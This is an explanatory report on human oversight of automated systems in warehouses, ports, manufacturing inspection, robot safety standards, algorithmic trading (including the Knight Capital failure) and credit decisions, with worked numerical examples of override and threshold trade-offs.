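Warehouse workers also override software, often without thinking of it as a decision. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer, according to slides by the researcher Imdahl.

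If every change really added 50% to an order's packing time, the changes would increase total packing time by about 3%. But some of these orders would probably have been slow to pack anyway. A packer may change boxes only after failing to fit everything into the first one, in which case forbidding the change would not save the time.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't follow the instructions exactly or prefers not to. For example, the algorithm's best answer might be a box that holds everything only if the items go in at precise angles, which is impractical for someone with hundreds of orders to pack.

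The researchers then trained a new algorithm to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and to change the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that this could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

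This is good evidence that software can learn from people's overrides, because the orders were assigned at random. But the prediction was far from perfect. Under the old algorithm, workers used the prescribed box or a smaller one for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm prescribed a larger box for all of them, many orders would ship in bigger boxes than they needed. The packing time saved has to be worth more than the extra cardboard and van space.

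### Telling local knowledge from habit

A manager might overrule the software because of a fact it lacks, such as a festival near the shop next weekend, or out of habit, regardless of what it recommends. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on shop orders, found that managers constantly put off orders the system recommended and rushed to place ones it hadn't recommended. That looks more like habit, but this isn't proof, since a manager may sometimes have a good reason to wait.

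A firm can ask managers to record a reason for each override, but it also needs to know what would have happened without it. Suppose the software recommends 100 umbrellas, and the manager orders 70 and sells them all. Nobody knows whether the other 30 would have sold. One solution is for the firm to follow the software's recommendation in a small random share of these cases and compare the profits with those from the overrides it allowed.

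Suppose a chain of shops does this and estimates how 1,000 overrides affected its profits:

| Reason recorded | Overrides | Average effect on profit | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local event | 300 | £4 gain | £1,200 gain |
| None | 700 | £3 loss | £2,100 loss |
| All overrides | 1,000 | £0.90 loss | £900 loss |

Banning all overrides, as the bottom row alone would suggest, would save the chain £900, but banning only the unexplained ones would save £2,100. Managers might then start writing "local event" every time, so the chain would have to keep testing whether that reason still predicted a gain.

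The log can also improve the software. Once the chain knows that festivals affect demand, it can add a calendar of local events to the data, and the software can order the extra umbrellas itself. Training the software to copy past overrides would be riskier, because it would learn the managers' habits along with their knowledge. In this example, 70% of the overrides it copied would lose money.

### Amazon's plan to limit overrides

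The field experiments on merchants and packers predate today's AI. The most detailed recent evidence comes from news reports about Amazon, which in 2026 was testing software that decides where warehouse staff should work. One tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon's internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year, though Amazon says these figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models.

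Some managers kept bypassing the software. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, describes how one manager asked for the controls to be switched off soon after Amazon first tried enforcing them, and a product manager agreed within minutes. Managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in the number of packages and moved people away from urgent work. One asked whether it accounted for some workers being much better than others at a particular task.

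These complaints sound like local knowledge, but the documents also describe managers who kept more staff than they needed and altered time records to hide the extra hours. A manager who wants her own area to do well has a reason to keep spare people there, even if another area needs them more. So an override can be well informed and still be bad for the warehouse as a whole.

In its documents, Amazon treated the overrides mainly as an obstacle. One document, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, reads: "Enforcement is our highest-leverage mechanism and we’re doubling down". One of Amazon's targets for 2026 was to reduce the number of manual changes to staffing. That number is a poor measure of success, because removing a useful override would lower it just as much as improving the software.

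Amazon disputes this account. It says it is testing the tools in only a few American warehouses, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the complaints came from a handful of people during an early pilot.

One internal document argued that Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right, since a recommendation that nobody follows produces no result to check. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, have managers record what they would have done instead, and compare how many packages were processed on those shifts and on the others. It would then learn which complaints were justified before it removed anyone's discretion.

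Asking managers to approve every change would not work well either. A check every three minutes adds up to 200 in a ten-hour shift, too many for a manager to consider properly while doing the rest of her job. It might be better to let the software move people by default but allow a manager to keep someone in place for an hour if she gives a reason. If Amazon does enforce the staffing plan, it can't fairly blame her for a backlog she tried to prevent.

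A firm that restricts routine overrides still needs some protection against absurd decisions by the system. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes pricing algorithms that tracked competitors and ended up offering a textbook for $23 million. In another case, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost small sellers up to £100,000. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how managers at the online fashion retailer Zalando monitor its pricing algorithms and override them where necessary. Simple upper and lower limits could also have caught the textbook and penny errors without anyone reviewing ordinary prices.

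Limits like these would be sensible for AI agents that order stock or negotiate with suppliers. No field experiments seem to have been published yet on when people should overrule such agents. The timing of an override would matter more than it does for a box, because the supplier may hold the firm to a contract once the agent has agreed to it.

### Workers who cannot overrule the system

Warehouse workers often have less discretion than their managers. Amazon uses algorithms to direct workers, set productivity targets and flag people who miss them, according to an article carried by BloombergQuint. Amazon says most of its processes allow for human oversight or intervention. But a supervisor's power to intervene doesn't much help a worker who has to decide immediately whether to lift something heavy alone.

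Suppose the target is 300 items an hour, or 12 seconds each, but ten of the items are heavy and take 30 seconds each to lift safely. A worker who lifts those ten safely will finish 285 items and miss the target by 5%. Software that records only her speed can't distinguish her from someone who took a three-minute break. She can make up the time and improve her score by lifting the heavy items unsafely, but she risks getting hurt.

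This example shows how a fixed pace could cause injuries, but not how often it does. BloombergQuint quotes workers who describe feeling like cogs in a machine, but these interviews are better evidence of what the job is like than of injury rates. To measure the effect on safety, a firm could compare injuries among similar workers at different target speeds, or adjust the target for heavy items and see whether injuries fell.

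Delivery drivers face a similar problem when someone else decides whether and where they drive. In the winter of 2023, officials closed major roads in Southern California during a record storm. Eidelson (2026) reports in *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* that Johnathon Ervin, whose company delivered packages for Amazon, thought his drivers should obviously stay home. American officials later pursued a case about how much control Amazon had over its contract drivers. That control matters for safety as well as employment law, because a contractor who employs the drivers may be held responsible for a journey he had no real power to cancel.

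To stay safe, workers need to be able to refuse an unsafe instruction without the software penalizing them, but they don't need the power to redesign a route or choose their own targets. A firm that denies them this right to refuse should be held responsible for the injuries that follow. Firms should also record refusals, since several drivers refusing the same road may be the first sign that the map is wrong.

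### Tianjin's driverless terminal

The container terminal that opened at Tianjin port in northern China in October 2021 shows what work remains for people when machines do most of the moving. It has 92 driverless vehicles, according to Yan, Guo and Liu (2026) in *Tianjin Port's green solutions go global*. Software assigns their work, and they plan their own routes between the ships and the yard. Operators control the quay cranes remotely, and one person can oversee six yard cranes at once, 侯 and 赵 (2026) report in *活力中国调研行丨无人装备上岗 津门智造提速*. The port group's vice-president says the terminal needs 200 workers, compared with 800 at a traditional one, according to Riviera's *Chinese port reveals the future of logistics*.

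Tianjin doesn't seem to publish how often a person has to step in. A manager told Asia Business Daily, in *'100% Automation Rate' Smart Port, China Tianjin Chichai Port*, that "human intervention is minimal" and that staff deal with problems remotely, but gave no number. Xinhua's *Tianjin Port pursues full-process automation in N China* (2025) has the closest published figure: more than 88% of the port's large container equipment is automated. Automated equipment may still need a lot of help, so this figure doesn't show how often people intervene.

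The missing figure matters because it determines how many machines one person can look after. If each of the six yard cranes needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need the operator at once about 0.6% of the time. If each needs help 10% of the time, this rises to about 11%, and ships will wait longer. These overlaps will be more common still if one fault, such as a network failure, affects several cranes together, as the San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's cars.

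Some of the port's improvements have come from correcting the system itself. The first version of the dispatch software predicted trip times poorly, so vehicles couldn't reliably drop off one container and collect another on the way back. Staff combined the terminal's road network with a detailed map, revised the predictions and simulated more than a hundred situations using past data. They finished the new version in April 2026 and tested it on real ships in May. 刘 and 梁 (2026) report in *天津港* that on the day one ship was in port, vehicles carried containers in both directions on 29% of runs, and equipment use rose by 19.8%. One day is a small sample, and the port may have chosen a good one. The terminal's technology manager says the next step is to reduce manual intervention as far as possible.

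Cheng Weidong, an experienced driver at the port, also spent years working with engineers to turn advice such as "slow down before a turn" into exact speeds, turning angles and braking distances for the vehicles, according to *Robots learn from old hands at Tianjin Port* (2026). He says drivers are becoming trainers and supervisors of the new systems. Their successors may never have driven a truck on the quay, which raises the same concern Bainbridge noted about later generations of plant operators.

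## In manufacturing, who judges a defect and who stops the line?

At Tianjin port, an experienced driver helped engineers turn his skill into instructions for machines. Toyota makes this a condition of automating anything. According to its description of its production system, people must do a job thoroughly by hand, simplify it until anyone could do it, and learn to recognize when it is going wrong before they build a machine for it. The machine must then be able to detect a problem and stop. Toyota calls this principle jidoka, loosely translated as "automation with a human touch".

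### Machines that stop themselves

Jidoka began with Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, who in 1896 developed a power loom that stopped when the crosswise thread broke. Ordinary looms kept weaving flawed cloth, so somebody had to watch them. Toyoda's looms needed no watching, so one operator could run several at once, according to Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*.

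In a car plant, a machine stops when it detects an abnormality, and a display board called an andon lights up to alert the workers. They fix the immediate fault, look for its cause and change the process so that it doesn't happen again. Workers can also stop the line themselves by pulling a cord when they notice something suspicious. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* calls the machine's stop mechanical jidoka and the workers' stop human jidoka.

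Stopping a line is expensive, but letting it run with a defect can be worse. Suppose a line finishes one car a minute, and a worn tool starts leaving a bolt loose. A ten-minute stop means ten fewer cars. If nobody notices the loose bolts until final inspection four hours later, workers have 240 cars to repair. The plant can therefore tolerate quite a few false alarms for each real one.

Jidoka avoids one problem Bainbridge described, since nobody has to watch a machine that nearly always works. It doesn't solve the other, because whoever answers the alarm still has to understand the process well enough to fix it.

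A machine can also stop only for faults it can detect. A broken thread is easy to detect, but a faint scratch on a shiny panel is not, and many factories now use cameras and machine learning to look for such defects. *Admittance-Based Surface Alignment for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a division much like Toyota's, in which automated systems are increasingly good at finding possible defects, while people are still needed to classify them and decide what to do.

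### A worked example with two thresholds

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 200 (2%) are defective. A camera system gives each part a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for parts that look more likely to be defective:

| Score | Good parts | Defective parts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 8,790 | 5 |
| 10 to 20 | 600 | 10 |
| 20 to 80 | 350 | 60 |
| 80 to 90 | 50 | 40 |
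| Above 90 | 10 | 85 |

The factory automatically passes parts that score below 20 and rejects those that score above 80. An inspector judges the 410 in between. If she catches 90% of the defective parts she sees and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, she misses 6 defects and rejects 7 good parts. The camera has already passed 15 defective parts and rejected 60 good ones, so the totals are 21 missed defects and 67 false rejections.

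The next table shows what happens if the factory moves the thresholds. The first row is for an inspector who judges everything with the same accuracy, an optimistic assumption because people tire.

| Passed automatically | Rejected automatically | Parts for the inspector | Defects missed | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10,000 | 20 | 196 |
| Below 20 | Above 80 | 410 | 21 | 67 |
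| Below 10 | Above 80 | 1,020 | 12 | 79 |
| Below 20 | Above 90 | 500 | 25 | 18 |
| Below 10 | Above 90 | 1,110 | 16 | 30 |

Lowering the first threshold from 20 to 10 prevents nine missed defects but gives the inspector 610 more parts to check. At 20 seconds each, that takes almost three and a half hours. The extra checking would be worthwhile for brake parts but probably not for coat hooks. The general rule for setting thresholds depends on both the harm from missed defects and the time spent checking.

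Raising the second threshold from 80 to 90 saves 49 good parts and adds only half an hour of work. However, it also lets through four more defects, because the inspector passes some parts that the camera would have rejected. A second look can therefore make the product less safe.

As with the invoices, the inspector is responsible for the parts she judges, and the manager who set the thresholds is responsible for the rest. The 15 defective parts that the camera passes will reach the customer unless a later test or sample check finds them.

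Makers of medicines have good reason to accept more false rejections. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) describes a system that rejects a whole product if any region looks defective. If a product had ten regions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject almost 10% of good products. The developers had to readjust the thresholds to keep false rejections within the project's limits. The client also required the system to do at least as well as their manual inspection.

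### A measured deployment in Turkey

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a working assembly line at Silverline, a Turkish kitchen appliance maker. A robot arm moves a camera over each cooker hood, and software flags possible defects on the glass and metal. An operator looks at every flagged spot and decides whether to accept the hood.

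Checking a hood took 61 seconds with the new system, down from 82, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators found the work less mentally demanding and looked at the product 82% less often. Several also felt less engaged and were wary of leaving decisions about quality to the AI.

The software was about 85% accurate at detecting defects. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the backlit icons on the buttons for defects. The team looked for the causes of poor images, much as Toyota would. They rearranged the lights, put an anti-glare filter on the camera and retrained the software on new pictures.

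Ünal and colleagues considered 85% acceptable for a pilot because the operator checks everything the software flags. Those checks catch false alarms but not missed defects, and an operator who looks at the product 82% less often is also less likely to spot a scratch that the software has missed. The results are good evidence of a saving in labour, but they are weak evidence about quality because they don't include how many defects got through before or after the change.

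Accuracy can't fill this gap, because it reveals very little when defects are rare. In the worked example, a camera that passed every part would be 98% accurate.

### When production changes after the test

The right thresholds can also change. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) stud
ies circuit board inspection, in which a camera checks the soldering and sends anything suspicious to a person. About 99% of these alarms were false. The researchers trained models to clear false alarms before they reached the person, aiming to remove at least 40% of them while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects.

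Two models met both targets, on average, when tested on a random sample from the same period as the training data. The researchers then ran them on later data from the same factory, in the order it was recorded. The models still removed about 40% to 78% of the false alarms, but they let through 5% to 15% of the real defects, missing the 1% target from the first batch onwards. The test replayed past data, so no faulty boards reached customers, but a factory that had relied on the first test would have shipped some.

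The factory might not have found out for a while, because nobody inspects the boards the model clears. Pfab and Rothering suggest checking a random sample, but that would reveal problems slowly, as with the Utah prescriptions. In the worked example, an inspector who rechecked 100 automatically passed parts a day would find roughly one defective part a week. The factory could also run parts with known defects past the camera every shift, which would quickly reveal a failing camera or a bad threshold, though not a new type of defect.

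### Robots that work within reach of people

The robot at Silverline works close to its operator, so its mistakes could injure someone. Factories traditionally kept robots behind fences. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes two ways to work without a fence. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops as they approach. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits the robot's force to prevent serious harm.

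The distance needed for the first method depends mostly on how quickly the robot can stop. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second. The sensors take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, so she covers 0.8 metres before it stops. If the arm was moving towards her at one metre a second and slows down steadily, it covers another 0.3 metres. The sensors must therefore detect her when she is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. An arm that moved at 0.25 metres a second and took 0.1 seconds to stop would need only about 0.36 metres.

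Here the machine monitors the person, as Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951. Unlike a driver, she doesn't have to notice a failure and take over.

With force limiting, safety depends on where and how the robot touches someone. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the rules treat a trapped hand differently from an arm that the robot pushes aside. The rules limit both force, which matters most for broad contact, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. A force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms, produces 5 newtons per square centimetre over a padded area of 20 square centimetres, but 200 newtons per square centimetre on an edge of half a square centimetre.

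A robot that is safe with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a blade. This is why the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO (2025), only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. The workpiece matters because a small hot metal bolt can be more dangerous than a large box of paper tissues.

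The revision moves the rules for working beside people from a separate document into the main standard. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and sets out how reliable each safety function must be, on a scale from a (lowest) to e. By default, an emergency stop must meet level c. A protective stop, which a safeguard such as a sensor triggers, must meet the stricter level d by default, presumably because people depend on it when they haven't noticed the danger. A designer can depart from these default ratings only after a more thorough risk assessment. Every application also needs a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second.

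### What the maker, the integrator and the employer must do

Three parties share the work of making a robot safe. One is the integrator, the company that combines the robot with its tools and installs it in the factory.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | Build and test the robot's own safety functions, such as stopping and limiting speed |
| Integrator | Assess the risks of the whole application, install safeguards and verify that they work, including the limits on contact |
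| Employer | Make sure the integrator has delivered a safe system, train workers, follow safe procedures and reassess the risks when the work changes |

The international standard covers the first two in detail. The American version adds a third part for employers, which experts from the United States and Canada wrote because ISO's rules didn't cover that area, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). The addition is important because risks often come from how a factory uses or rearranges a robot rather than from the robot itself, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). For example, an employer who swaps a gripper for a cutting tool invalidates part of the integrator's assessment, and the integrator and the maker may never find out.

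In Europe, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers. This presumption took effect on 7 September 2026 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). But a new regulation replaces the underlying directive on 20 January 2027, and the current list of approved standards lapses the same day. The Commission will presumably have to list the robot standard again under the new law.

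### Tesla's reversal in 2018

A factory can also automate too much. In 2017 Elon Musk boasted that robots would give Tesla an advantage over older carmakers, Business Standard reports. By April 2018 Tesla was making about 2,000 Model 3 cars a week instead of the planned 5,000, according to Inverse. Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "Humans are underrated". *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk turned back to human workers.

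Musk thought Tesla should have introduced the automation in stages, with workers on the line, an approach similar to Toyota's rule of doing the job by hand first. His account is not a controlled comparison, and the robots were only one cause of the delays. His account is also weak evidence about today's robots, which can learn tasks that Tesla's engineers had to program step by step.

### Humanoid robots in car plants

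Carmakers are now testing such robots, starting with narrow jobs. BMW is expanding its trials of humanoid robots at Spartanburg in South Carolina and at Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). At Spartanburg, the Figure 03 robot sorts incoming components and puts them into carts in the order the line needs them. Automated vehicles then take the carts to the line, according to Сергеев's Russian news report *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (2026). Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that people were still faster than humanoids in August 2026.

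Sorting is a sensible first job because a person or a machine further along can catch a wrong part before anyone fits it to a car. The robot still has to be very reliable, because if it placed 99% of parts correctly, it would misplace ten in a shift of 1,000, and each mistake could stop the line.

The robots' maker, Figure, has published results for a harder setting. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels, in 30 homes they hadn't been in before. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. A factory varies much less than 30 homes do, so these figures probably understate how well the robots do at BMW. But they suggest that moving a robot to a new task or plant would require new testing.

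Walking robots also complicate who can stop the machine. Brakes can usually hold a fixed arm still when it loses power, but a robot balancing on two legs may fall on whoever pressed the button. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hazards of movement when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, and legs presumably count as one. A plant that uses humanoids therefore has to assess this danger separately, and the simplest precaution is to keep people far enough away that a robot can't fall on them.

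## In finance, who decides when trades are too fast to review and refusals need reasons?

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one, so people have to control it by setting limits beforehand and shutting it down afterwards. In lending, by contrast, a bank usually has time to consider an application, and the law often entitles the people it refuses to know why.

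### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on shares it had never meant to trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the code without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 it wrote new code that reused the switch that turned on Power Peg.

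| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code on the router's servers. A technician misses one of the eight, and nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 before the market opens, but nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server runs Power Peg, which no longer has a working counter, so it keeps sending orders. Senior staff see large positions building up. |
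| After 9:30 a.m. | Technicians look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which makes those run Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

The faulty code was handling only 212 small customer orders. It traded about 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million for each order.

Nobody could have approved these trades one by one. At five seconds each, reviewing all of the roughly 4 million trades would have taken one person more than 5,500 hours. The people watching at Knight saw that something was wrong but couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits for each account, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system.

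An automatic limit would have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. At that rate, even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

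Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data left over from an exercise. It fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The router contained no AI, but any program that trades faster than people can follow could fail the same way, including one that learns its own strategy.

### Limits, kill functions and halts

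American rules already required better controls than Knight had. Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker must automatically block orders that exceed its credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The SEC (2013) reports that Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under this rule. It was still in force in September 2025, when the SEC extended the rule's paperwork requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025).

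The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year, which makes someone answerable for them but doesn't test whether they work. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months before the failure. In its reviews, the company had mostly listed its existing controls and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires checks on orders before they leave the firm. One check, which might have stopped Knight's router early, limits how often a strategy can repeat itself before the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

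Under the European rules that Better Regulation reproduces, exchanges must also limit how many orders each member sends per second, have mechanisms to manage volatility, and be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks. In the US, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% stops trading until the next day.

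| Control | Who decides, and when | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on orders | The firm's managers, before trading starts | Stop mistakes that stay within the limit |
| Kill function | Staff at the firm or exchange, once they notice a problem | Undo trades that have already gone through |
| Market-wide halt | Exchanges and regulators, who set the trigger in advance | Stop mistakes that push some shares up and others down, as Knight's presumably did |

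How well a limit works also depends on the rules for overriding it. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* summarizes guidance on both hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which a trader can override. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, but the same trader could approve the rest by dismissing the warnings without reading them all. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and British regulators later fined it £61.6 million.

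The crash that followed in Nordic markets led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to review how firms limit their orders. In its non-binding guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA states that the rules on algorithmic trading apply if an algorithm sets the price, timing or size of an order, even if a trader has to approve the order before it goes out.

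A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. This guidance matters more for AI than it did for Knight's router, whose code changed only when someone rewrote it.

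### When a credit score counts as the decision

A bank has time to have a person review every loan application, but that person may not actually make the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to refuse a significant decision made solely by a machine, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for someone at the company to step in.

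A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighted her data, saying the weighting was a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

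The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumers a loan. The judges were also concerned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

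Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a credit agency in this position needs one of its exceptions even if no borrower complains. The reasoning resembles ESMA's view of traders who approve an algorithm's orders, since in both cases a machine determines the important part of the decision even though a person acts last.

The judgment doesn't define "strongly", and refusal rates alone won't settle it. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Loan officers at one bank read every file and usually agree with the score because it is accurate, while officers at the other sign without reading. A bank that wants to show that its officers decide needs other evidence, such as how long they spend on each file or whether they catch errors planted in some of the scores. (The EU's AI Act separately lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses that call for human oversight.)

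### What a lender has to explain

In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her about the assessment suggested, if anything, that her credit was very good.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe what it actually did so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be more useful. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she can see.

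Suppose a lender requires 60 points, and an applicant has 51 because a missed payment last year lowered her score by 12. The lender could tell her that she would have reached 63 without it. If the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, she can then have her record corrected.

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so letting applicants check the facts behind a refusal is one of the few ways to catch a wrongful one.

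Explanations of this kind can also be accurate but useless. When a model has hundreds of inputs, there may be many changes to them that would have reversed the result, and a lender could cite one that the applicant can neither check nor act on, such as being five years older.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low. This duty applies whether a machine or a loan officer decided, which avoids the argument about what "strongly" means, but it doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider the case.

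### Do loan officers improve on the score?

If the law pushes lenders to keep people involved, it matters whether those people make better decisions. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), an early field experiment, studied lenders who used a credit-scoring company's model to make monthly credit decisions. A randomly chosen half of the lenders were given a slider to adjust the model's score to reflect their own judgement.

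*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when the slider led lenders to depart from the model's recommended credit line, late payments fell by more and customers placed bigger orders. This is good evidence that the lenders had information the model lacked. However, the experiment assigned the slider at random, not the individual adjustments, and having the slider may also have made lenders look at their customers more carefully.

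*Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending, found that loans approved through an algorithmic process earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those approved through a human one. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky, complicated ones. This is a problem for any lender that plans to automate the easy applications and give people the rest, because people don't necessarily have an advantage on hard cases.

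The two experiments are compatible because one let people adjust a machine's score and the other compared people with a machine. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain more precisely when people help. They studied loan officers at a small-business lender who decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when a decision involved more soft information, such as an impression from a conversation with the owner. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. For example, an officer who earns a bonus for every loan has a reason to speak well of a weak applicant. In the car-loan experiment, too, the machine's advantage was larger around cut-offs where such conflicts were likely.

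How loan officers use the AI also seems to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

The duty to give reasons is harder to meet when loan officers rely on soft information. An officer who lowers a score because the applicant seemed evasive may be right, but the applicant can't check an impression as she can check a missed payment, and the impression may partly reflect prejudice. A lender could require officers to record a specific reason for each adjustment and then compare how the loans turn out, much as the shops in the earlier example tested their managers' overrides. It would still learn little about the applicants its officers would refuse, unless it approved a small random share of them.

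### Fraud alerts

Banks also screen payments for fraud, usually by selective automation. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software blocks the 500 most suspicious payments, of which 450 are fraudulent. It sends the next 5,000 to reviewers and lets the rest through, including 200 frauds. Of the payments sent to reviewers, 350 are fraudulent and the other 93% are legitimate. At four minutes each, the reviews take about 333 hours a day, which requires nearly 50 people working seven hours each.

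Because so many alerts are false alarms, reviewers should start with the payments that have the highest expected loss. A £2,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of £200, while a £30 payment with a 60% chance has an expected loss of £18.

The bank can also text the customer and ask whether she made the payment. This costs less than having an employee review it, and she has better information. But it works badly when a fraudster has persuaded her to send the money herself, because she will confirm that the payment is hers. Employees' time is probably better spent on those cases.

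### AI agents that move money

AI agents bring some of the speed of trading to ordinary banking. *The Mills Review*, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and predicts that consumers will soon have their own agents. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025) that the new risks come mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace".

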